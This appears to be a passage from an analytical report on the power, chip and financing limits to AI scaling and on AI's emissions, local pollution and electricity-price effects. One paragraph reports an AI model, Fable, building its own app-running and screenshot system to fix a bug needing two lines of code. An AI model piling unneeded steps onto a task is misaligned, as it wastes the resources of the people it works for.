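| Computing capacity | 3.2 times | 4.0 times | 3.3 times (largest site) |
| Money for chips | 2.1 times | 2.7 times | 3 times (OpenAI), 4 times (Anthropic) |

The last row uses Epoch AI's *Data Insights* figure for total compute spending, which includes the cost of serving users. Supplies at the frontier are growing fast enough for a fourfold trend, but power and computing capacity are growing too slowly for a fivefold one. If training runs stop getting longer, as they may around 2027, each requirement rises by another 26%.

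The world's AI compute is growing more slowly than the largest training run, so that run needs a rising share of the world's chips. If Grok 4 used 200,000 H100s, it took up about 2% of the world's AI compute in mid-2025. If the largest run grew fourfold a year and the world's compute grew 2.5-fold, that share would reach 10% around the end of 2028. By comparison, OpenAI had only about 6% of the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2025, and that covered all its work.

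### Power

Arshad (2026), in the Fortune article *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which found that power supplied to data centres has risen by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has risen by 2% a year. These are long-run averages, so they don't show the current pace. Because data centres take about 5% of grid capacity, 19% growth takes up an extra 1% or so of grid capacity, half of what 2% grid growth adds. If both rates continued, data centres would need all the new capacity by about 2030.

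Delays are a more immediate problem. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that she expects 50–60% of data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year timelines that developers are counting on. Works in Progress reports that in 2025 PJM, a large US grid operator, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand. Local opposition may delay projects further, since voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

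The main alternative to a grid connection is an onsite gas-fired plant. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15–27 GW of data-centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States, where it forecasts about 100 GW of total data-centre capacity. Its satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of the planned American projects have started clearing land or building. Off-grid sites also need spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load, so developers must install 30–70% more generating capacity than the site demands. Turbines are also scarce after orders rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA doubts that onsite gas is a faster route to power for the industry as a whole.

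Epoch AI argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. As Ostrovsky puts the case, energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Epoch AI's figures for the New Carlisle data centre allow a check. The site has about 1.1 GW of capacity and cost $35 billion, slightly more per gigawatt than the $25–30 billion that S&P Global (2026) estimates. Suppose that the owner spreads this cost over five years, runs the site at 80% of capacity and pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

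- Capital: $35 billion ÷ 5 = $7 billion a year.
- Electricity: 1.1 GW × 8,760 hours × 80% × $0.10 per kWh = $0.77 billion a year.

Electricity is then about 10% of the total. If its price tripled, the owner would pay an extra $1.5 billion a year, far less than the $7 billion lost if the finished site stood idle for a year. On these figures, xAI's choice to build its own gas-fired supply makes sense. Ostrovsky reports that the company brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

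But this shows only that one company can outbid other buyers. If every developer offers more for the same turbines, the price rises immediately, but supply grows only as manufacturers expand. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity, but assumes this without testing it against the supply of chips.

Data centres could free up grid capacity without new power plants by using electricity more flexibly. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could accommodate another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at peak times, equivalent to shutting down fully for 22 hours. Operators would have to pause work or switch to batteries, and Ostrovsky notes that they would already be doing this if it were easy. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, which would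 help. Power shortages therefore seem more likely to delay or relocate particular sites than to stop growth over the next two or three years.

### Chips and memory

The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to an October 2026 study by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales data.

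Memory is the main shortage. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor so that it can supply parameters quickly. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. According to Somala, advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and memory, limited chip production in late 2024, and memory became the limit in 2025. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

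Other chip designers can relieve a shortage of Nvidia's products. Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, so they don't relieve the memory shortage. Developers can save memory by compressing the key-value cache, but mixture-of-experts models need extra memory.

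Counting FLOP may understate the growth in useful capacity. Epoch AI's Jason Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

If chip supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, power will become a tighter limit. With 40% more arithmetic per watt each year, AI's power capacity would have to grow 1.8-fold a year, from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 170 GW at the end of 2028 and 545 GW at the end of 2030. The 2030 figure is more than twice what the IEA expects for all the world's data centres. Either chip sales must slow before then or the IEA's forecast is much too low.

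### Money

Capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026, to at least $700 billion. FactSet (2026) expects more than $690 billion that year from the five largest spenders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's forecast for the year rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

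The Decoder cites Epoch AI's estimate that these five companies' capital spending is growing by 70% a year. If performance per dollar also improves by 49% a year, their computing capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as chip sales. But their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, is growing by only 23% a year. Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that this had happened by the second quarter.

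The companies are still highly profitable, and they can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large technology companies' bond sales for AI will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. But if spending and cash flow were both running at $700 billion a year in mid-2026 and kept growing at the same rates, spending would exceed cash flow by about $960 billion a year by mid-2028, three times the 2026 bond sales.

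The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. The Bank warns that such links make stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the Bank puts the large technology companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt.

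Whether investors keep lending depends largely on AI revenue, which has grown faster than spending. Ostrovsky puts revenue growth at major AI companies between 2.2-fold a year at Z.ai and 10.6-fold at Anthropic. Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year and reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue keeps growing faster than costs, it will eventually cover them, but growth of 10.6-fold a year can't last long. These rates also don't show whether a company makes a profit.

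If capital spending could grow only as fast as operating cash flow, computing capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Analysts already expect spending growth to slow. The Next Web cites a Reuters estimate that the five companies' annual spending will rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, which implies growth of only about 30% in 2027. But analysts raised their forecast for 2026 by half within six months, so they may be underestimating 2027 as well. Money is the least predictable of the three limits because investors can change their minds much faster than manufacturers can build factories.

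### When a larger model pays for itself

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how large a model a profit-seeking company should train. Their company has no competitors. It chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of tokens it sells, T. If a dollar buys H FLOP, then

profit = price × T − (6ND + 2NT) ÷ H

The company's two costs are training and inference. The price per token falls as the company sells more tokens and rises with the model's quality, because each customer buys only if the model is good enough for their work. Quality is the smaller of aN^α and bD^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and a and b measure how efficiently the company's methods use each. When the data term is the smaller one, adding parameters without more data doesn't improve quality.

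For a small increase in size, the larger model pays for itself if

T × (rise in price per token − rise in inference cost per token) > rise in training cost

The same rule gives a rough answer for a doubling in size. Suppose a company replaces a model of 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, with one twice as large trained on twice as much text. Training compute rises from 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, roughly what an H100 provides at $2 an hour and 28% utilisation, the extra training costs $7.2 million, and inference costs 40 cents more per million tokens. If customers will pay $1 more per million tokens (an invented figure), the company gains 60 cents per million and recovers the extra training cost after 12 trillion tokens, or 24 billion answers of 500 tokens. If they will pay only 30 cents more, the company loses 10 cents per million tokens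 and cannot recover the training cost at any volume of sales.

Hao and Merrill then calculate how fast the most profitable training budget could grow. This depends on γ, which describes how the price customers will pay rises with quality. The price rises in a straight line with quality at γ = −1, and by the same amount with each doubling of quality at γ = 0. The table gives upper limits on yearly growth in training spending, assuming that better methods make compute three times as effective each year.

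| Hardware | Limit at γ = −1 | Limit at γ = 0 | Spending growth needed for fivefold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar rise 37% a year | 7.6 times | 4.1 times | 3.6 times |
| No improvement | 4.7 times | 3.0 times | 5.0 times |

Hao and Merrill conclude that training compute is growing too fast to be profitable at γ = 0, and that γ would have to be about −0.77 to justify the fivefold trend. But their limits are in dollars, while the fivefold trend is in FLOP. With hardware improving by 37% a year, fivefold growth in FLOP requires only 3.6-fold growth in dollars, which is below the limit of 4.1. Correcting the units in their general formula changes the break-even value of γ from −0.77 to about −0.62.

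Even after the correction, the spending may be unprofitable, because the limits are only upper bounds. The limit for γ = 0 also looks loose, since the general formula gives only about 1.4-fold for γ just below zero. The conclusion about stalled hardware still holds, because if hardware stalls, spending grows as fast as compute, and fivefold growth exceeds both limits.

The result changes if developers run out of fresh text. The fixed amount of text then determines the best model size, and better hardware only makes that model cheaper to train, so the most profitable training budget shrinks. The theory leaves out competition, reinforcement learning and the possibility that better models speed up research. It is more useful for identifying what profitability depends on than for judging whether today's spending is too high. The most important unknown is how much more customers will pay for a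 better model.

### Why efficiency has to keep doubling

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) separates the compute in a scaling law from the physical resources that supply it. Each further cut in the reducible loss multiplies the FLOP required, so a developer with a fixed energy supply can make steady progress only if the FLOP per joule also keep multiplying. Lu counts gains from chips, number formats, model designs and software toward this efficiency.

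Suppose that a developer uses the same power every year and that the compute from each year adds to the total. If efficiency doubles β times a year, Lu's formula for the reducible loss after t years, as a share of its starting value, is

(1 + (2^(βt) − 1) ÷ (β ln 2))^(−κ)

where κ is the compute exponent. With 0.178, the exponent from the Chinchilla refit, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute.

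| Efficiency doubles | First halving | Second halving |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 48 years | 2,350 more years |
| Every two years | 8.3 years | 11 more years |
| Every year | 5.1 years | 5.6 more years |
| Every six months | 3.0 years | 2.8 more years |

The second halving takes 49 times as long as the first without doublings, but about as long as the first with them. Chip improvements of 40% a year, on their own, correspond roughly to the second row. Adding a threefold yearly gain from better methods gives roughly the last row, although much of that gain may depend on continued growth in compute.

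*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) gives a more dramatic example, in which cutting the loss from 1.0 to 0.68 nats takes about 3,000 years without doublings and 20 years with a doubling every two years. It leaves out the irreducible loss and uses an exponent of 0.048, so the 48 years in the table are a better guide to the size of the effect.

Larger budgets can replace efficiency gains for a while. If power grew 2.3-fold a year and efficiency stayed constant, the first halving would take about 4.5 years. But ten years of that growth would raise a training run's power from 80 megawatts to 330 gigawatts, a 4,100-fold increase. Lu's conclusion therefore holds over decades, but not necessarily over the next few years.

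### What slower compute growth would do to progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of AI time horizons. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress depends on the growth of experimental compute.
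3. If compute for training and experiments grows more slowly, both sources of progress slow down in the same proportion.

They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon followed a power law in training compute fairly closely, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an agent that can complete a one-month task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years.

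Those dates assume the old trend of horizons doubling every seven months. METR's November 2026 figures, a horizon of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, imply much shorter delays. If capital spending grew only as fast as cash flow, compute growth would fall from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year, and by the proportional rule the doubling time would rise to about 5.5 months.

| Task length | Current pace | Slower compute growth |
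|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 14 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 34 months |

The delay is longer for harder tasks because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. But the rule may be too strict, because horizons began to grow about twice as fast without any sign that compute growth had doubled. Something else must have contributed. Reinforcement learning is a likely cause, though its effect may have been a one-time gain.

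METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) expected developers to offset part of a compute slowdown by investing more in algorithms. It also predicted substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. The best public models have now reached that range. Whitfill and colleagues leave such automation out of their main model by assuming that compute, not researchers' time, limits progress.

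An appendix adds research labour to the model. It assumes that algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress, and that algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and experimental compute. Both assumptions are invented. If compute growth halves and labour keeps growing as before, progress slows to 63% of its former rate instead of 50%. To prevent any slowdown, research labour would have to grow 2.5 times as fast as before.

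AI agents could conceivably supply that much labour. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. But this doesn't measure how much more the researchers discover. Agents also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments, so they can't fully replace compute.

Evidence since Grok 4 gives some support to the view that better methods can compensate for slower growth in compute. If the largest training run had grown fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times the largest known run. Progress on benchmarks and time horizons has sped up anyway. But developers' total compute kept growing rapidly over the same period, so they could use more of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A slowdown in total compute, which has not happened yet, would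 be a much harder test of this view.

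## Weighing emissions, local effects and gains in efficiency

If supplies of power, chips and money keep up, people outside the industry will bear some of the burden through carbon emissions, air pollution and possibly higher electricity bills. Each of these depends on how much electricity a data centre uses and where that electricity comes from.

### From electricity to emissions

The basic calculation is a single multiplication:

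emissions in million tonnes = electricity in TWh × carbon intensity in kg of CO₂ per kWh

Burning natural gas releases about 0.18 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh of heat. A turbine that converts 40% of the heat into electricity, the efficiency the IEA assumes for onsite plants, therefore emits 0.45 kg per kWh. The whole US power industry emitted about 1,485 million tonnes in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Dividing that by roughly 4,400 TWh of generation gives an average of 0.34 kg per kWh. A one-gigawatt data centre that runs at 80% of capacity uses 7 TWh a year:

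| Supply | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | Yearly emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Onsite gas turbines | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Average US grid | 0.34 | 2.4 |

By the same method, training Grok 4 would have emitted about 230,000 tonnes of CO2 on gas power, or 170,000 on the average grid, based on the middle estimate of 513 GWh. On the average grid, a chat message that uses 0.3 Wh emits 0.1 grams, and a coding-agent prompt that uses 150 Wh emits about 50 grams. These figures leave out methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines, and the emissions from making chips and buildings.

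The average can also misstate the effect of new demand, because a new data centre causes particular power plants to run more and later causes companies to build new ones. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that US power-sector emissions rose by 4% in 2025 because coal generation rose by 13%, partly to supply data centres. The effect on new construction is harder to predict. In the baseline of Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026), higher data-centre demand more than doubles the solar capacity added each year from 2031 to 2035. Under conditions that favour fossil fuels, the extra demand leads mainly to more gas plants.

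### What clean-power contracts change

Technology companies often report much lower emissions because they buy renewable electricity under long-term contracts. Location-based accounting uses the carbon intensity of the local grid, while market-based accounting uses that of the electricity a company has bought. If the one-gigawatt site is on the average grid and its owner buys 7 TWh of wind power a year, its annual emissions are 2.4 million tonnes under location-based accounting and zero under market-based accounting.

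The methods give different results because the wind farm may be far from the site and may generate at other times. When the wind drops, gas or coal plants may supply the site. The IEA finds that data-centre companies' renewable contracts equal almost half of the sector's electricity use, so the choice of method could roughly halve the sector's reported emissions. Matching purchases to consumption hour by hour reduces the difference between the methods. The IEA calculates that wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of hourly demand at about the same cost as matching only the annual total.

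Neither method shows whether a contract led to new clean power. Microsoft's contract supports the restart of a closed 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, which adds low-carbon supply. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, which is already running, so other customers may have to replace that electricity with gas power. Location-based figures are therefore the better starting point for estimating emissions, with credit for contracts that demonstrably add clean supply.

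### The scale of the climate effect

The IEA projects that data-centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the world electricity sector's emissions. Its Base Case expects their electricity use to grow about 2.5-fold from 2025 to 2035, so carbon intensity would have to fall by about a fifth, to 0.29 kg per kWh. At that intensity, BloombergNEF's higher demand forecast would mean about 690 million tonnes.

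The IEA forecasts that gas will account for roughly a third of the growth in data centres' electricity supply to 2030, and renewables for somewhat more. By then, gas would provide about 30% of the total and coal about 20%, mostly in China.

BloombergNEF's November 2026 account is more worrying because it focuses on gas plants built at data centres. If all those announced in the United States were built, they would emit 345 million tonnes a year, about as much as the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2035. BloombergNEF puts the increase at 10% of US power-sector emissions in 2025, but 345 million tonnes is 23% of the total that Fortune gives. The lower percentage may count only emissions beyond what the grid would have produced for the same electricity. Fortune gives a figure of 318 million tonnes for 99 proposed plants.

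Both totals are far above what is likely by 2030. The IEA expects onsite gas plants to meet only 9–20 GW of data-centre demand by then. At an average load of 70%, they would emit about 25–55 million tonnes a year, or 2–4% of current US power-sector emissions. The longer-term risk is that owners who build gas plants as a stopgap will keep running them after they get a grid connection, because they have already paid for them. BloombergNEF therefore favours faster grid connections in developed markets, but warns that they can increase fossil-fuel generation where the grid relies heavily on coal.

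### Air pollution in Memphis

Gas turbines also emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 analysis, done for TIME by University of Tennessee researchers, which found that nitrogen dioxide concentrations rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus after the company installed turbines, reportedly without pollution controls. The timing and location make the turbines a likely cause, but a before-and-after comparison can't by itself rule out changes in traffic, weather or other industry. The finding is also about air quality, not cases of illness.

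The IEA describes a Tennessee site, evidently the same one, that initially had more than 400 megawatts of turbines and cut back when it got a 150-megawatt grid connection. Unlike the harm from carbon emissions, this kind of harm depends heavily on location. The same turbines would do less damage with better controls or farther from homes, even if the data centre used as much electricity.

### Electricity prices

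Data centres can lower or raise electricity prices. Power lines and plants cost about the same to own however much electricity they deliver, so higher sales spread that cost over more units. But if demand outgrows the existing equipment, the cost of adding more can raise prices.

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compared inflation-adjusted prices across 48 states. From 2019 to 2024, the states with the largest increases typically had shrinking electricity sales, partly because customers had installed solar panels. The study accounted for gas prices, renewable-energy mandates, storm damage and California's wildfire costs. It is good evidence that growing demand doesn't always raise prices, but weaker evidence about AI's effect on them, because state averages can hide local increases, the regression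 did not separate data centres from other customers, and utilities may pass on costs years after they arise.

More recent evidence from the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, however, suggests that data centres raise prices. Ostrovsky reports that an independent market monitor found wholesale prices there were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that data centres contributed up to a quarter of the increase, or 19 percentage points. Some industry observers blame flawed forecasts by the grid operator, PJM, rather than actual demand. They note that Texas, which also has many data centres but relies less on forecasts in its pricing, had a much smaller increase.

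The IEA's account gives both sides some support. PJM holds auctions to secure generating capacity in advance, and higher forecasts of peak demand push up the price. Prices reached the regulatory cap in successive auctions, and PJM's monitor named expected data centres as a key reason. But the forecasts may count the same project more than once, and changes in how PJM credits gas plants also reduced the available supply. Some of the expected demand may therefore not be real, but data centres could still have raised prices, because customers can end up paying for capacity to serve sites that nobody builds.

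The two findings are compatible because one concerns retail prices up to 2024 and the other concerns wholesale prices in a region that has since run short of capacity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) finds that large data-centre loads did not appear to change the historical link between growing demand and lower prices, but cites PJM as a warning that the link may not last. Regulators can also decide who pays. From January 2027, Virginia will put many users above 25 megawatts in a separate rate class with minimum charges and exit fees.

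### Whether efficiency lowers total use

Greater efficiency would reduce both emissions and pressure on the grid if people's use of AI stayed the same. The rebound effect is a rise in use, caused by greater efficiency, that offsets some or all of the saving:

rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving

If better software should save 100 GWh but extra use reduces the saving to 60 GWh, the rebound is 40%. When the rebound exceeds 100%, total consumption rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. The IEA sees this dynamic in AI, where efficiency lowers costs and so encourages wider adoption.

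The size of the rebound depends on how much an improvement lowers the price. Electricity is about 10% of the cost of a large AI site, so halving electricity use alone would lower the total cost by only 5%. If use of AI rose with the inverse square of the price, a strong response assumed here for illustration, it would grow by 11% and cancel 11% of the electricity saving. If better software halved the chip time as well as the electricity for each task, the cost would halve, use of AI would quadruple and total electricity use would double. Better cooling, which saves only electricity, is therefore much more likely to reduce total energy use than better algorithms.

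Energy per task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by 50% in 2025. These trends alone don't prove a rebound. Programmers may have adopted agents because the agents became capable enough, and investors may have paid for data centres in the hope of future revenue. Some of the growth in electricity use would have happened without any gain in efficiency.

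To separate the effect of price on use from the effect of model changes, researchers need to measure how use responds to price while the model stays the same. A provider could lower the price for randomly chosen customers and count the extra tokens they use. Researchers would also have to allow for chip shortages, when operators fill any chip time they save with other work, so greater efficiency produces more answers but hardly lowers electricity use. The IEA's High Efficiency Case does not account for any rebound in use. Its electricity use is 15% below the Base Case in 2035, and an 18% rise in use would cancel that saving.

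Growth in training can outweigh gains in efficiency. In 2022 Patterson and colleagues expected the carbon footprint of training to plateau and then shrink if the field adopted the best available practices. That has not happened for the largest runs. Their energy use has grown about 2.9-fold a year, so the carbon emitted per unit of energy would have had to fall by about two-thirds every year to keep emissions level. Emissions from these runs could still plateau if the runs stop growing, though experiments and reinforcement learning could keep total training emissions rising.

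### Energy that AI could save elsewhere

AI can also reduce energy use in other industries, for example by helping steelmakers control their furnaces. The IEA estimates that existing applications could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies adopted them across whole sectors. That equals 3,750 TWh, roughly three times the electricity that data centres use that year in the Base Case, though the comparison is loose because much of the saving would be fuel rather than electricity.

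The saving depends on wide adoption, which is far from achieved. Most successes so far are individual projects. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, which limits the data available for training. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which could cancel the whole saving.

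Even saving the full 13.5 exajoules would be a weak argument for larger language models. Many of these applications use older machine-learning methods or small specialised models, which typically need orders of magnitude less energy than frontier models. Companies could get most of the savings without another tenfold increase in training compute.

### When a model is good enough

Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, asks when further improvement will stop justifying the increasing money and energy it requires. He compares language models with airliners, which kept getting faster until supersonic flight proved too expensive for the time it saved. Raffel doubts that someone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can solve research problems in mathematics. He also describes how Anthropic's Fable built its own system for running an app and taking screenshots to fix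 a bug that needed only two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and suggests that developers put more effort into shrinking models that are already good enough.

This is convincing for short, familiar tasks, but less so for long ones. Claude Fable 5.2 matched professionals on only 41.3% of freelance projects, so better models could still be much more useful there. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because the cost of a given AI ability falls five- to tenfold a year, whereas supersonic flight stayed expensive. Developers make many good small models by distilling large ones, so stopping work on large models could slow progress on small ones too.

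For a single question, greater accuracy is worth paying for if

fall in error rate × cost of an error > extra cost of the answer

A long reasoning answer uses about 3.6 Wh more than an ordinary one, which adds 0.04 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kWh. If electricity is a tenth of the full cost, the answer costs about 0.4 cents more to provide. If reasoning prevents one error per hundred answers, it is worth the extra cost when an error costs the user more than about 40 cents. A mistake in a contract or a computer program easily costs more than that, but a clumsy sentence in a casual message probably doesn't.

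The energy matters more when a company makes long reasoning the default. A billion unnecessary reasoning answers a day would use an extra 1.3 TWh a year and emit about 450,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on the average US grid. The IEA recommends matching model size to the task, but finds that competition and users' expectations encourage companies to provide more capability than the task needs.
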